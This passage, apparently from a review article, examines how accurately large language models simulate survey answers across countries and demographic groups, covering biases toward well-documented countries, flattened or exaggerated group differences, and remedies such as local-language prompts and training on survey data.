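A model whose accuracy varies less between countries can still be less accurate in its worst country. ChatGLM3-6B's accuracy is about 0.61 in its worst country, lower than GLM-4-9B's accuracy in its worst country. Because a uniformly poor model would look equal, Jian and colleagues also report a combined score, the square root of the average JSD times the index. ChatGLM3-6B still comes first on this score, with 0.096 against GLM-4-9B's 0.113 (lower is better). GLM-4-9B is nevertheless the best choice if the aim is the highest accuracy in the worst-simulated country.

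The ranking of models by evenness is also sensitive to how questions are weighted and which topics are included. When the researchers weighted questions equally instead of topics, the new ranking of models correlated with the old one at 0.93 for accuracy but only 0.57 for the evenness index. Leaving out one topic at a time moved one model's index over a range of 0.030, more than the difference between the most and least even models (0.026). The ranking of countries is much more stable. When topics were left out one at a time, its average correlation with the original ranking was between 0.94 and 0.98, depending on the model.

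The ISSP results confirm that accuracy differs between countries and that the most accurate model is not the most consistent across them. However, the most consistent model is Mistral-7B instead of ChatGLM3-6B. The ISSP test is also a weak check on the differences between rich and poor countries, because it covers only 20 countries, more than half of them European and none Latin American.

### Wealth, internet use and government

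Jian and colleagues calculated rank correlations between the models' accuracy for each country and a series of national indicators. Accuracy was higher for countries with a higher GDP per person, more internet users, a better score on an index of innovation, and better scores on the World Bank's governance indicators, which cover matters such as the rule of law and corruption. These correlations were significant for most of the nine models after a correction for the number of tests.

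The researchers also compared accuracy with countries' scores on the cultural scales of the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. Most models did worse in countries with high "power distance", where people accept large inequalities of power, and better in countries that score high on individualism and on indulgence, the free enjoyment of life. Hofstede's other three scales correlated less strongly with accuracy.

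*Simulating human well-being with large language models* (Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee et al., 2025) found a similar pattern with different models. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini predicted the life satisfaction of 64,000 World Values Survey respondents, 1,000 from each of 64 countries. The models used profiles with 46 traits to predict each person's answer on a scale from 0 to 10. Their average errors ranged from 1.57 to 1.80 points, compared with 1.37 for a linear regression fitted to other respondents.

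The researchers calculated the expected error for each person from that person's traits, then averaged these expected errors by country. The averages were higher in countries with lower incomes, less internet access and more inequality, partly because of who lives there. All methods, including the regression, made their largest errors for people who were dissatisfied with their lives, so a country with many dissatisfied people would be harder to predict even for a method with no Western bias.

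The pattern also has exceptions. GPT-4o mini and Llama had their smallest errors in the Netherlands and their largest in Ethiopia, but Gemma had its smallest in Iraq and its largest in Mexico. Iraq was among the hardest countries in another study, which used a different question and score.

### Iraq and the pull towards better-documented countries

Accuracy may differ because models have so much more information about some countries that their answers for other countries become more like the answers for those countries. Jian and colleagues give the example of family trust in the United States and Iraq. In the survey, about 60% of Americans and over 95% of Iraqis say they trust their family completely, but GLM-4-9B predicts around 40% for both.

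The model fails to distinguish between the two countries on this question. Its prediction is also 20 points off for Americans, so it has not simply reproduced the American answer. The prediction is closer to the American figure partly because that figure is less extreme.

If all the other answers are merged into one option, the model gives 40% to "trust completely" and 60% to everything else. This prediction has a 1 − JSD of 0.97 for Americans and 0.72 for Iraqis. A guess of 50% for each option would score 0.99 and 0.79. Although this guess uses no information about either country, it also appears more accurate for the United States.

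The researchers then compared the two countries on all the questions. On more than half, the model's prediction for Iraq was closer to the real American answers than to the Iraqi ones, especially where the two countries differed most. Predictions that are too evenly spread could also produce some of this pattern. A better test would check whether the predictions for Iraq are closer to American answers than to those of other countries whose opinions are similarly divided.

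Jordan provides clearer evidence of a pull toward American answers. Asked to choose between freedom and security, 70% of Americans choose freedom and 90% of Jordanians choose security. When prompted in English, Qwen2.5-72B gave freedom a probability of 100% for Jordanians. Excessive caution cannot explain such a confident wrong answer. When prompted in Arabic, the model gave security a probability of 79%, so it had learned at least some association between Jordanians and that choice.

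Other work also suggests that models' answers lean towards Western values, though not always American ones. According to *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), when models answer as a "typical person", their answers fall among those of Catholic European countries on a map of cultural values. Naming a country moves the answers towards that country's, but consistently not far enough.

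A model can also apply one pattern to every country without taking it from the rich ones. In the life-satisfaction study, income made a larger difference to people's satisfaction in less developed countries than in highly developed ones. All four models predicted nearly the same effect in both, which was too small for the less developed countries and too large for the highly developed ones.

### Too little text

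Models may also be less accurate for some countries because their training data includes too little text from them. Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, using 94 World Values Survey questions with GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o. They paired each of 21 languages with a country, such as Hausa with Nigeria, then asked the questions in that language and told the model to answer as a citizen of that country.

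The share of the world's websites in each language served as an estimate of how much text was available for training. English accounted for about half of all websites, while Hausa and Shona accounted for about 0.0001% each. The logarithm of this share explained 72% of the differences in error between languages for GPT-4-turbo and 44% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's error rate was more than five times higher for the languages with the fewest websites than for those with the most.

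These figures depend on an unusual definition of error, which counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the country's real average by at least 50% of that average. On a ten-point scale, a prediction of 3 is wrong if the real average is 2, but a prediction of 5 is acceptable if the real average is 8. Many of the survey's ethical questions ask whether something is justifiable, from 1 for "never" to 10 for "always". In countries where most people answer "never", even small differences count as errors. Ethical values were one of the three topics on which errors were clearly more common for languages with few websites. With a stricter threshold of 10%, error rates were high for nearly all languages and the link with the number of websites was weaker.

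The link between a language's share of websites and accuracy also depends on which languages are included. It weakened when the researchers removed English, Spanish and Portuguese, which people speak in many countries. They also excluded Mandarin because 18 questions were missing from the Chinese survey and two more were worded differently. However, Mandarin also did not fit the pattern, since its error rate was unusually high for a language used on 1.2% of websites.

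The gap in error rates between languages with few websites and languages with many was 10 points smaller for GPT-4o than for GPT-4-turbo. The number of websites was the same for both models, so developers can narrow the gap without waiting for more websites, although part of the narrowing came from GPT-4o doing worse in English.

A shortage of text about a topic, as well as about a country, can make predictions less accurate. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four models to predict how people in 125 countries would estimate the share of their compatriots willing to give 1% of their income to fight climate change. When the models had only the country's name, the correlation between their predictions and the real country averages was between −0.12 and 0.10. Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average error of 7.6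 points, compared with 5.4 from guessing the worldwide average for every country.

A newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, also estimated how many people would themselves contribute, using each country's name and figures such as income, education and temperature. Its estimates had almost no correlation with the real answers (−0.05) and were off by 35 points on average. The survey's website shows country results only through an interactive display, which may have kept them out of the training data.

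More text from a country would not improve accuracy if it misrepresents what people there think. Kazemi and colleagues found the largest deviations in countries including Ethiopia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe, and pointed out that censorship can make online text a poor guide to opinion. People who write online may also differ from the rest of the population in age, class and sex.

### Translation

Some apparent errors may come from differences between questionnaires. Jian and colleagues used English prompts in their main test, while most respondents had answered a translation. If the two versions differ in meaning, the model and the respondents have answered different questions.

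The native speakers who checked the questionnaires for Kazemi and colleagues found several such cases. In the Hausa version, a word used for "crime" means "terrorism". The English statement is that children suffer when a mother works for pay, but the Vietnamese version is about a mother who spends too much time working. Someone could easily agree with the Vietnamese version and reject the English one. The Shona version had wording that sounded unfamiliar.

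Two studies together suggest that neither mistranslation nor a model's poor command of the local language fully explains the gap in accuracy between countries. Kazemi and colleagues gave the model the same local wording as the respondents and still found large gaps. However, a model that answers badly in Hausa may know little about Nigerians' values, or it may not understand Hausa well. Jian and colleagues avoided this language problem by using English prompts, and they still found lower accuracy in poorer countries.

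### How predictable each country is

Countries also differ in how easy their answers are to match, but which country is easier depends on the score. A simulated respondent who always says "trust completely" would match over 95% of Iraqis but only about 60% of Americans, so Iraq would be the easier country for this question if the score were individual accuracy. Iraq was the harder one for GLM-4-9B when scored by 1 − JSD, because the model spread its probabilities too widely.

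Near-unanimous answers could thus lower a country's score in the study by Jian and colleagues, but would usually raise it in SocioBench. If predictability explains the low scores in both, Iraqis must agree with each other more than Americans do, and South Africans less than Europeans do. That is possible, but neither study tested it.

Jian and colleagues checked whether diversity within a country was related to accuracy, and found a median correlation of just 0.13 across the nine models. They measured diversity by how much groups within a country differ from each other, so a country scores zero if 95% of every group gives the same answer, but also if every group is evenly split. The check makes it less likely that divisions between, say, young and old people explain the results, but it doesn't measure how lopsided opinion is overall.

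Kazemi and colleagues came closer to testing this by comparing error rates with the spread of people's answers, and they found almost no relationship. But their model predicted an average, which is much less sensitive to the spread than a distribution or an exact match.

Sample size has a smaller effect. Canada has 4,018 respondents in the World Values Survey and Iraq has 1,200, so the Canadian groups tend to be larger and their answer shares less noisy. On a five-option question, sampling noise would lower a perfect model's 1 − JSD by about 0.024 on average with groups of 30 people, and by 0.007 with groups of 100. That difference of 0.017 is small compared with the 0.14 gap between GLM-4-9B's best and worst countries.

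Chen and colleagues object that SocioBench lacks a baseline without a language model, which therefore also matters for comparisons between countries. Researchers could use the public survey files to calculate two such baselines for each country, one that gives every option an equal share and one that uses the average answers of all the other countries. If Iraq scored as far below the United States with these baselines as it does with GLM-4-9B, the gap would not be evidence that the model knows less about Iraq.

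### What the correlations can separate

The correlations with national indicators are unlikely to be due to chance or to one unusual topic. When Jian and colleagues left out each topic in turn, at least 90% of the correlations kept the same direction. Agreement between the nine models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they were probably trained on much of the same text.

Accuracy may also differ between countries because their populations differ in age or income. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) warns that claims about which countries a model represents better need methods that account for these differences. Jian and colleagues partly do this by comparing similar groups in every country, but SocioBench's averages by continent are not adjusted for them.

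The correlations cannot identify which national characteristic matters, because rich countries also tend to have more internet users, better-rated governments and more individualistic cultures. GDP and the rule of law would correlate with accuracy even if only the amount of text about a country affected it. They would also correlate with accuracy if models had plenty of text about every country but leaned towards individualistic values. Powdthavee and Geiger note that neither earlier work nor their own study can separate misrepresentation from a lack of data.

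Countries where these characteristics diverge are more useful, but there are few of them and their results conflict. GPT-4o did better in Swahili and Hindi than their shares of websites would suggest, which Kazemi and colleagues tentatively attribute to the use of English in Kenya and India. Yet Nigeria and Zimbabwe, where English is also an official language, were among the countries with the largest deviations.

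Changing a model's training text tests the effect of that text on accuracy more directly than comparing countries does. Jian and colleagues evaluated a version of Llama 2 with extra training on Arabic. Its accuracy was 3.4% higher than the original's for Morocco but 1.2% lower for Jordan. More text in a country's language can therefore help, but a shortage of Arabic text alone does not explain Jordan's low score.

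## Do models blur the differences between groups or exaggerate them?

GLM-4-9B predicted the same level of family trust for Americans and Iraqis, although the real levels differ by about 35 percentage points. Chen and colleagues found the opposite error in the same survey, where models greatly exaggerated how much people's answers depend on traits such as education. A model can make both errors by giving everyone with a similar profile the same typical answer.

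Researchers often call this blurring "flattening", but they use the word for two different errors. A model's answers may vary too little within a group, so that all its simulated women answer alike, or differ too little between groups, so that its simulated women answer like its simulated men. Only the second error contradicts what Chen and colleagues found.

### Too little variety within groups

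Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models from 2023 with 3,200 Americans on open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. Each model answered 100 times for each of 16 identities. By nearly every measure of variety, the models' answers were more alike than those of people with the same identity. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 usually covered only three.

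At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, yet its answers were still less varied than people's on three of four measures.

The researchers attribute the lack of variety in the models' answers to training that rewards a model for producing the most likely text. This explanation is incomplete, because such training normally uses log-loss, which rewards a model for matching the true probabilities. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that later training on human preferences narrows the answers. This is also incomplete, because one of the four models had no such training and its answers still varied too little.

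The study also found that some model answers resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than the group's own answers. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border, although the impairment was hardly relevant to the question.

Models' answers to closed questions also lack variety. In SocioBench, Llama-3.3-70B concentrated its answers on fewer options than the respondents did. In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?*, Boelaert and colleagues (2025) found that models' answers on each topic were strongly biased and varied little, and that the bias changed at random from one topic to the next. Their questions came from the World Values Survey (WVS), according to *Probable but Not Valid* (2026).

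Low variance in a model's answers limits how far apart the group averages can be. If the standard deviation of all answers is 0.3, the averages of two equal-sized groups can differ by at most 0.6. But a group's average can still predict its members' answers very well if answers vary little within each group, so low variance alone does not support some researchers' conclusion that models give nearly the same answers for every group.

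### How less variety makes a trait look more important

Chen and colleagues measure how strongly a trait predicts answers with η² (eta squared), the share of the variation in answers that group membership explains:

η² = variance between group averages ÷ total variance

It is 0 if all groups have the same average and 1 if everyone in a group gives the same answer but the groups differ. The researchers calculate it once for people and once for the model, and subtract:

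index = model η² − human η²

A positive index means that the model makes the trait more predictive than it really is, which they call over-determination.

Suppose two equal-sized groups of people have average scores of 2.8 and 3.2 on an attitude scale that combines several questions. Each average is 0.2 from the overall mean of 3, so the variance between groups is 0.2² = 0.04. The standard deviation within each group is 1.0, so the total variance is 1.04 and η² is 0.04 ÷ 1.04, or about 4%. The table compares these people with three simulated populations.

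| | Group averages | Standard deviation inside each group | η² |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.8 and 3.2 | 1.0 | 4% |
| Model with too little variety | 2.8 and 3.2 | 0.3 | 31% |
| Model with averages too far apart | 2.4 and 3.6 | 1.0 | 26% |
| Model with the same answers for both groups | 3.0 and 3.0 | 0.3 | 0% |

The model with too little variety gets both averages exactly right, yet its index is 27 percentage points. Flattening within groups and over-determination can therefore be the same error measured in two ways. A model that gives identical answers for both groups cannot show over-determination, because its index is negative.

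A model that gives everyone in a group that group's most common answer can exaggerate differences between groups on some questions and hide them on others. If 55% of one group and 45% of another agree with a statement, the model's answers show everyone in the first group agreeing and everyone in the second disagreeing, so a gap of 10 points becomes 100. If 60% and 95% agree, the model's answers show everyone in both groups agreeing, and the 35-point gap disappears.

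### What Chen, Zhu and Zheng found

Chen and colleagues suspect that models do something like this. With the single-answer prompt, the index for the WVS questions was significantly above zero in 31 of 32 question–group pairs for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B, 30 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 22 for Llama-3.1-8B. Correcting for the number of tests barely changed the counts. The results were less uniform with Cramér's V, a measure of association that ignores the numeric codes and the order of the options, and by which Sonnet over-determined 23 of the 32 pairs.

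The paper describes the 32 pairs as combinations of a question and a country, but it has only 16 WVS questions, so the pairs probably include a second grouping. One of its examples concerns education, and its groupings also include age and sex.

The most striking American example is confidence in banks. The share of people with "a great deal" of confidence ranges only from 13 to 24% across seven categories of political views, and political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in people's answers, compared with up to 67% in the models' answers. On whether women should look after the home while men work, political views explain about 10% of the variation in people's answers and 60 to 69% in the models'.

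Larger models were no better. The median index on the WVS was 0.136 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.030 for Llama-3.1-8B, perhaps because the smaller model's errors were more varied.

The researchers then considered a company or government agency that uses simulated respondents to find the group, or "segment", with the strongest support for something. For each group, they calculated the share of answers at the high end of the scale, and compared the gap between the highest and lowest groups with the gap in the real answers.

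| | US General Social Survey | World Values Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap relative to the real gap, Sonnet | 2.3 times | 2.5 times |
| Range of medians across the models | 1.3 to 4.1 times | 2.0 to 4.7 times |
| Cases where Sonnet's top group was the wrong one | 50% | 72% |

These figures combine several ways of grouping people, and the wrong-group rates are for Sonnet's single answers only. In 28% of all WVS cases, the real groups differed by no more than 10 points but Sonnet's simulated groups differed by at least 25. For Haiku and Llama-3.3-70B, the figure was 41%. In one case, real groups with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, but Sonnet's simulated groups differed by 74 points.

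### How much of this is real?

The models could produce these inflated gaps even if they placed the groups' averages the right distance apart, because a narrower spread of scores within each group can also widen the gap. In the example with averages of 2.8 and 3.2, suppose the scores follow a bell curve and "high" means above 3. With a standard deviation of 1.0, 42% of one group and 58% of the other score high, a gap of 16 points. With the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.3, the shares are 25% and 75%, a gap of 50 points.

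Less variety within groups can't alone explain the largest increases in η², though. For the η² of political views on confidence in banks to rise from 1.5% to 67% with the same averages, the standard deviation within each political category would have to shrink to about a twelfth of its real size. On a question with three options, nearly everyone in a category would then have to give the same answer, which would change the averages.

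Small samples are a more serious problem for the comparisons between countries. Chen and colleagues calculated the human figures from the full surveys, but the models answered each WVS question for only about 91 people. If these people came from all 63 countries, there were one or two per country. With so few, country would seem to explain a great deal even if it had no effect. The average η² that chance alone produces is:

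chance η² = (number of groups − 1) ÷ (number of people − 1)

For country, this gives a chance share of 62 ÷ 90, or 69%, and the paper describes no correction for it. For political views in the American survey, with seven categories and about 99 people per question, chance accounts for only about 6%, far less than the models' 60 to 69%. The finding that models exaggerate political differences is therefore well supported, but the results for countries need a larger sample.

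The wrong-group rates are also hard to interpret. With one or two simulated people per country, even a perfect model would often pick the wrong country as the highest. Random guessing would be wrong half the time between women and men, about 86% of the time among seven political categories, and 98% of the time among 63 countries, so Sonnet's 50% and 72% may be better than guessing. A near tie also counts the same as a clear miss, although picking the second-highest group is a small error if it is only a point behind.

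### Both errors in one set of answers

An older study shows more clearly that a model's answers can vary too little while their averages are too far apart. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT 3.5 answer as 7,530 participants in the American National Election Studies and rate 11 groups, such as Muslims and liberals, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

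The overall averages were close to the real ones, and the groups were mostly in the right order. But the answers varied too little, and simulated Democrats and Republicans were more extreme than real ones, often by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Democrats, for example, liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did. These errors partly cancelled out in the overall averages.

The researchers also looked at how much more warmly partisans rate their own party than the other one. Among real partisans, this difference was 7.8 points larger than in 2012, with a standard deviation of 31.4. In ChatGPT's answers, it was 12.5 points larger, with a standard deviation of 16.1. The change in ChatGPT's answers was 1.6 times as large as the real one, and the spread was about half as large. Relative to the spread, the change was therefore about three times as large as among real partisans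 (0.78 standard deviations instead of 0.25).

A survey planned from ChatGPT's simulated answers would be far too small. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, a researcher would need 129 people based on the real data, but only 16 based on the simulated answers.

ChatGPT's answers also reversed some relationships. Bisbee and colleagues used regressions to estimate how traits such as age and income relate to the ratings. In 48% of cases, the estimate from ChatGPT's answers differed significantly from the estimate from people's answers, and in about a third of those it had the opposite sign.

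The exaggeration was weaker when the profile began with "I am" instead of "You are", although the average error was larger. Bisbee and colleagues note that people also exaggerate political divisions when they guess what others think. A model told to play someone else may reproduce that exaggeration instead of the views people hold.

Each simulated person's opinions are also too consistent with each other. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic Personas Distort the Structure of Human Belief Systems*, compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. A simulated person's opinions were much easier to predict from one another than a real person's. Analysts looking for political camps in simulated data would therefore find sharper divisions than exist among real people.

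### The profile can reverse the error

The same model can exaggerate or blur the differences between countries, depending on the kind of profile it is given. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* tested this with six WVS questions in Argentina, Australia, Germany, India, Kenya and the United States. The researchers calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each country's answers and the average of all six countries. They then divided the model's average divergence by the human one, so 100% means the differences between countries are as large in the model's answers as in the human answers.

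Each model simulated 300 people per country with each of two kinds of profile. The first kind specified only that the person was born and lives in the country, and the second described the person's personality, beliefs and lifestyle in detail.

| Model | Country only | Detailed profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 289% | 16% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 461% | 28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 439% | 27% |
| Llama-2-13B | 184% | 14% |

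The percentages make the errors look larger than they are, because the divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. When the researchers moved the real answers 20% closer to the six-country average, the divergence fell to 62% of its original value. By this rule, the models exaggerated the differences between countries to about 1.4 to 2.1 times their real size with the short profiles, and shrank them to between a third and a half of their real size with the detailed ones.

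The short profiles probably exaggerate differences because all 300 simulated people in a country have the same one. If the model nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, two countries with different typical answers will appear to differ almost completely. The traits in the detailed profiles came from the same list for every country and weren't matched to its population, so simulated Kenyans and Germans had similar mixes of traits. The blurring may therefore come from the profiles rather than the models. Wang's test on the European Social Survey avoided this problem by using real respondents' traits, but the country averages still had only 28% of the real spread.

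Either error barely changes the usual scores. If a model erased all differences between the six countries but got everything else right, its divergence from the real answers would be only 9% of the models' typical error. The detailed profiles gave a better match within countries in most of the tests, despite the blurring.

### When the order of the differences is right

Simulated group differences can still be useful when the simulated answers vary too little. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (Bafna, MacComas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 could predict which new questions would divide the residents of Baltimore and the surrounding county. The model answered as 1,271 people from the 2025 survey, using their traits and their answers to 258 questions. The researchers published its predictions for 22 new questions before the 2026 survey began, so the model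 could not have memorised the results.

The simulated answers varied less than people's, with an average variance of 0.06 compared with 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the model was good at ranking the questions by the size and direction of the differences between groups. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and real differences. It also gives the correlation between two random halves of the human respondents, which indicates how reliable the real ranking is.

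| Groups compared | Model and people | Two halves of the respondents |
|---|---|---|
| City and county residents | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Black and White residents | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Full-time employed and unemployed | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Conservatives and liberals | 0.08 | 0.35 |

The model failed on ideology, but conservatives and liberals differed so little on these questions that the real ranking of those differences was mostly noise. Many of the questions were about everyday local matters. Individual predictions could still be badly wrong. For example, the model predicted that Black residents would keep their windows open for less time than White residents, by 0.41 standard deviations, but in the survey Black residents kept theirs open slightly longer. The results support using simulated respondents to choose which questions to ask, but not to estimate the size of the difference between two groups.

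### Young and old people's loneliness

A model can also get the size of a difference right but its direction wrong. In the loneliness survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, people aged 18–34 were lonelier on average than people aged 65 and over in every country. Li and colleagues tested whether three models reproduced this difference. The table shows the older group's average minus the younger group's, on the scale from 3 to 9, so negative numbers mean younger people are lonelier.

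| Country | Survey | Mistral Small 4 | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | −1.00 | +0.93 | −0.23 | −0.93 |
| Italy | −0.89 | +1.23 | +0.65 | −0.86 |
| Poland | −1.10 | +1.37 | +0.39 | −0.63 |
| Sweden | −1.30 | +0.03 | −0.47 | −0.74 |

Only DeepSeek got the direction of the gap right in all four countries. Mistral clearly reversed it in three countries and Terra in two, and all five reversals occurred with all three wordings of the prompt. In France, Mistral's gap was almost exactly the right size but had the wrong sign. η² does not show this error because it depends on the square of the distance between averages.

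DeepSeek's accurate gap in France conceals two wrong averages. It gave younger people a score of 4.34 instead of 5.05 and older people 3.40 instead of 4.06. The errors nearly cancel when one average is subtracted from the other:

error in the gap = error for older people − error for younger people

With unrounded figures, the error in the gap is only 0.06 points. The error is this small partly by luck, because the errors from the three prompt wordings (+0.55, −0.20 and −0.17 points) largely cancel out when averaged. A researcher who checked only the average gap would conclude that DeepSeek was accurate and would underestimate how lonely both groups are.

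Mistral's average error fell in every country when Li and colleagues removed age from the prompt, so that both age groups received the same prediction. In Poland, it fell from 1.24 to 0.55 points. The errors with age included fit the stereotype of the lonely old person, but they did not test whether the stereotype caused the errors.

Terra appears to have had information about the age difference despite its reversed gaps. When the researchers asked it to estimate how scores were distributed in each age group, instead of answering as one person, it predicted that younger people were lonelier in all four countries. In Italy, its gap changed from +0.65 to −0.85, almost the same as the survey's −0.89.

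## What makes simulated answers more accurate, and does it narrow the gaps?

Researchers can ask the model for a distribution of answers instead of one person's answer, which corrected the direction of GPT-5.6 Terra's age gap in loneliness. They can also change the language of the prompt, tell the model more about the people, or train it further. Most of these methods raise average accuracy for at least some models. They most reliably improve accuracy in the countries where it is lowest when the model gets real answers from the people it simulates, but researchers often don't have those answers.

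### Prompts in the local language

Prompting a model in the respondents' language may make it draw more on what people in a country write themselves than on what outsiders write about them in English. Jian and colleagues tested this with eight models and 27 countries where Arabic, Chinese, Spanish or English is a main language, using questions from the official World Values Survey (WVS) questionnaires.

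In the earlier example of Jordanians choosing between freedom and security, switching from English to Arabic raised Qwen2.5-72B's probability for security from 0 to 79.2%, much closer to the 90% of real respondents who chose it. Accuracy on this question, measured as 1 − JSD, rose from 0.24 to 0.98. The researchers picked this case as an illustration, and typical gains were much smaller. Switching languages lowered accuracy for the two Llama-3 models in Arabic-speaking countries and for Qwen2.5-3B in Spanish-speaking ones.

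For four of the eight models, including GLM-4-9B and Qwen2.5-72B, the gains were similar across languages, and accuracy across countries became more even or stayed about as even. For the other four, the gains were mainly in certain languages, and accuracy became less even. Qwen2.5-3B's inequality index (the spread of the countries' accuracies divided by their mean) reached 0.104, nearly twice the highest value for any model in the English test of 59 countries.

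Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.72 in English-speaking countries and 0.66 in both Spanish- and Arabic-speaking ones. Prompts in the local language raise accuracy to 0.78 in the Spanish-speaking countries but don't change it in the Arabic-speaking ones, or in the English-speaking ones, where prompts were already in English. Average accuracy rises from 0.68 to 0.72, but the index also rises, from 0.042 to 0.068. Accuracy is now highest in the Spanish-speaking countries, and the Arabic-speaking countries are further behind the top group than before. Because accuracy doesn't fall in any country, the change is an improvement for research on a single country, but it adds a new source of false differences to comparisons between countries.

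Language is also a weak cue by itself. When Wedgwood and colleagues changed the language without naming a country, the answers from three of their four models moved slightly further from people's answers. Arabic, Chinese and Spanish all have far more text online than Hausa or Shona, so these results provide little evidence about the countries where text is scarcest.

### Real answers to related questions

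A model given only a short profile may rely on general ideas about a country. Jian and colleagues therefore added to the prompt how people with the same traits had answered three other WVS questions. In one example, the model must predict how important family is to an Ethiopian aged 18–24. The prompt first states that this person is 62.5% likely to call friends "very important", and 100% likely to say the same of religion and of work.

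The table shows results when a program chose the three questions by the words they shared with the target question. The figures for the worst country are approximate because they are calculated from the published gap and ratio between the best and worst countries.

| Model | Average accuracy, before and after | Worst country, before and after | Change in index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B | 0.739 → 0.768 | 0.66 → 0.71 | −48% |
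| ChatGLM3-6B | 0.675 → 0.746 | 0.61 → 0.71 | −22% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.628 → 0.711 | 0.55 → 0.66 | −41% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.627 → 0.710 | 0.56 → 0.67 | −39% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.623 → 0.642 | 0.57 → 0.59 | −14% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.602 → 0.637 | 0.55 → 0.59 | −32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.539 → 0.608 | 0.50 → 0.56 | −10% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.538 → 0.594 | 0.48 → 0.53 | −35% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.642 → 0.607 | 0.58 → 0.58 | −41% |

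GLM-4-9B's index falls from 0.0486 to 0.0255. Its accuracy in the best country stays at about 0.80, so the gap narrows because accuracy rises in the countries where it was lowest. Llama-2-7B's index falls almost as much, but because accuracy in its best country drops from about 0.69 to 0.65, while accuracy in its worst country doesn't improve.

The remedy also worked on the ISSP, where average accuracy across the nine models rose from 0.598 to 0.648 and the average index fell from 0.040 to 0.024.

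How the program chooses the related questions matters. Searching by meaning worked about as well as searching by shared words. In another version, the model first wrote its own commentary on the target question, and the program used that text to search. For Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the index from 0.0446 to 0.0716. Jian and colleagues suspect that the model's assumptions led the search to questions that confirmed them. When the model simulated Mexicans' trust in people of another nationality, for example, searching by shared words moved its prediction towards the real answers, and searching with its commentary moved the prediction back.

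The added answers come from the same people and the same survey as the answers the model has to predict, so this method only works for groups that someone has already surveyed. It can help a researcher fill in a question that some countries left out, but it can't help with a country that nobody has surveyed, where simulated respondents would save the most work.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from information about the country. The added percentages also show the model that people disagree, and spreading probabilities more widely often improves the 1 − JSD score. Giving the model another country's answers instead would test this. A statistical method given the same three answers would also be a useful comparison, since such methods have often matched language models elsewhere.

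### More local text and human preferences

If models lack text from some countries, training them on more of it should help. Jian and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with six versions given extra training on Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Thai or Turkish text. All the versions then had the same training in following instructions. Average accuracy rose for all six language groups, but the Arabic version gained only about 1.6%, doing better for Morocco and worse for Jordan. Arabic-speaking countries differ greatly, and a shared collection of Arabic text may cover some of them much better than others.

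Training on human preferences did not consistently help. The researchers trained five models to favour the better of two chatbot replies, as rated by either people or a GPT model. They used two training methods with each set of ratings, producing four versions of each model. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 0.627 to between 0.533 and 0.579, and its index rose in all four versions. Human ratings usually did less damage than GPT's, but neither made accuracy reliably more even.

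This is not surprising, because the ratings are about how a chatbot should reply, not how Jordanians or Mexicans answer surveys. It also fits Hu and colleagues' explanation that training that rewards the best reply makes a model give less common replies too rarely.

The training method mattered more than who gave the ratings. With the same human ratings and the same starting version of Llama-2, one method gave an accuracy of 0.83 and the other 0.60. The higher score is above GLM-4-9B's, but it may reflect more evenly spread probabilities rather than better knowledge of people.

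### Training on survey results

Cao and colleagues trained models directly on the task. The prompt contains a WVS question and a country, and the researchers read off the model's probability for each answer option. Training then adjusts the model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these probabilities and the real shares:

loss = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ ÷ qₖ)

Here pₖ is the share of people in the country who chose option k, and qₖ is the model's probability for it. The loss is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and it grows quickly when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people choose.

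The training data covered 46 countries and 150 questions, on subjects such as social values, trust and migration. The researchers held back eight African countries, a set of medium-GDP countries, and the questions about politics. The table shows 1 − JSD for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For the last column, they replaced the country in the prompt with another chosen at random.

| Test | Before training | After training | After training, wrong country named |
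|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, familiar questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| Medium-GDP countries, familiar questions | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.833 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.764 |
| Average | 0.613 | 0.823 | 0.786 |

New questions are much harder for the trained model than new countries. Training helped as much for African countries as for the others, so it neither opened nor closed a gap between them. The averages hide some weak results. In Egypt and Tunisia, the trained model was much worse at picking the most common answer on new questions than on familiar ones.

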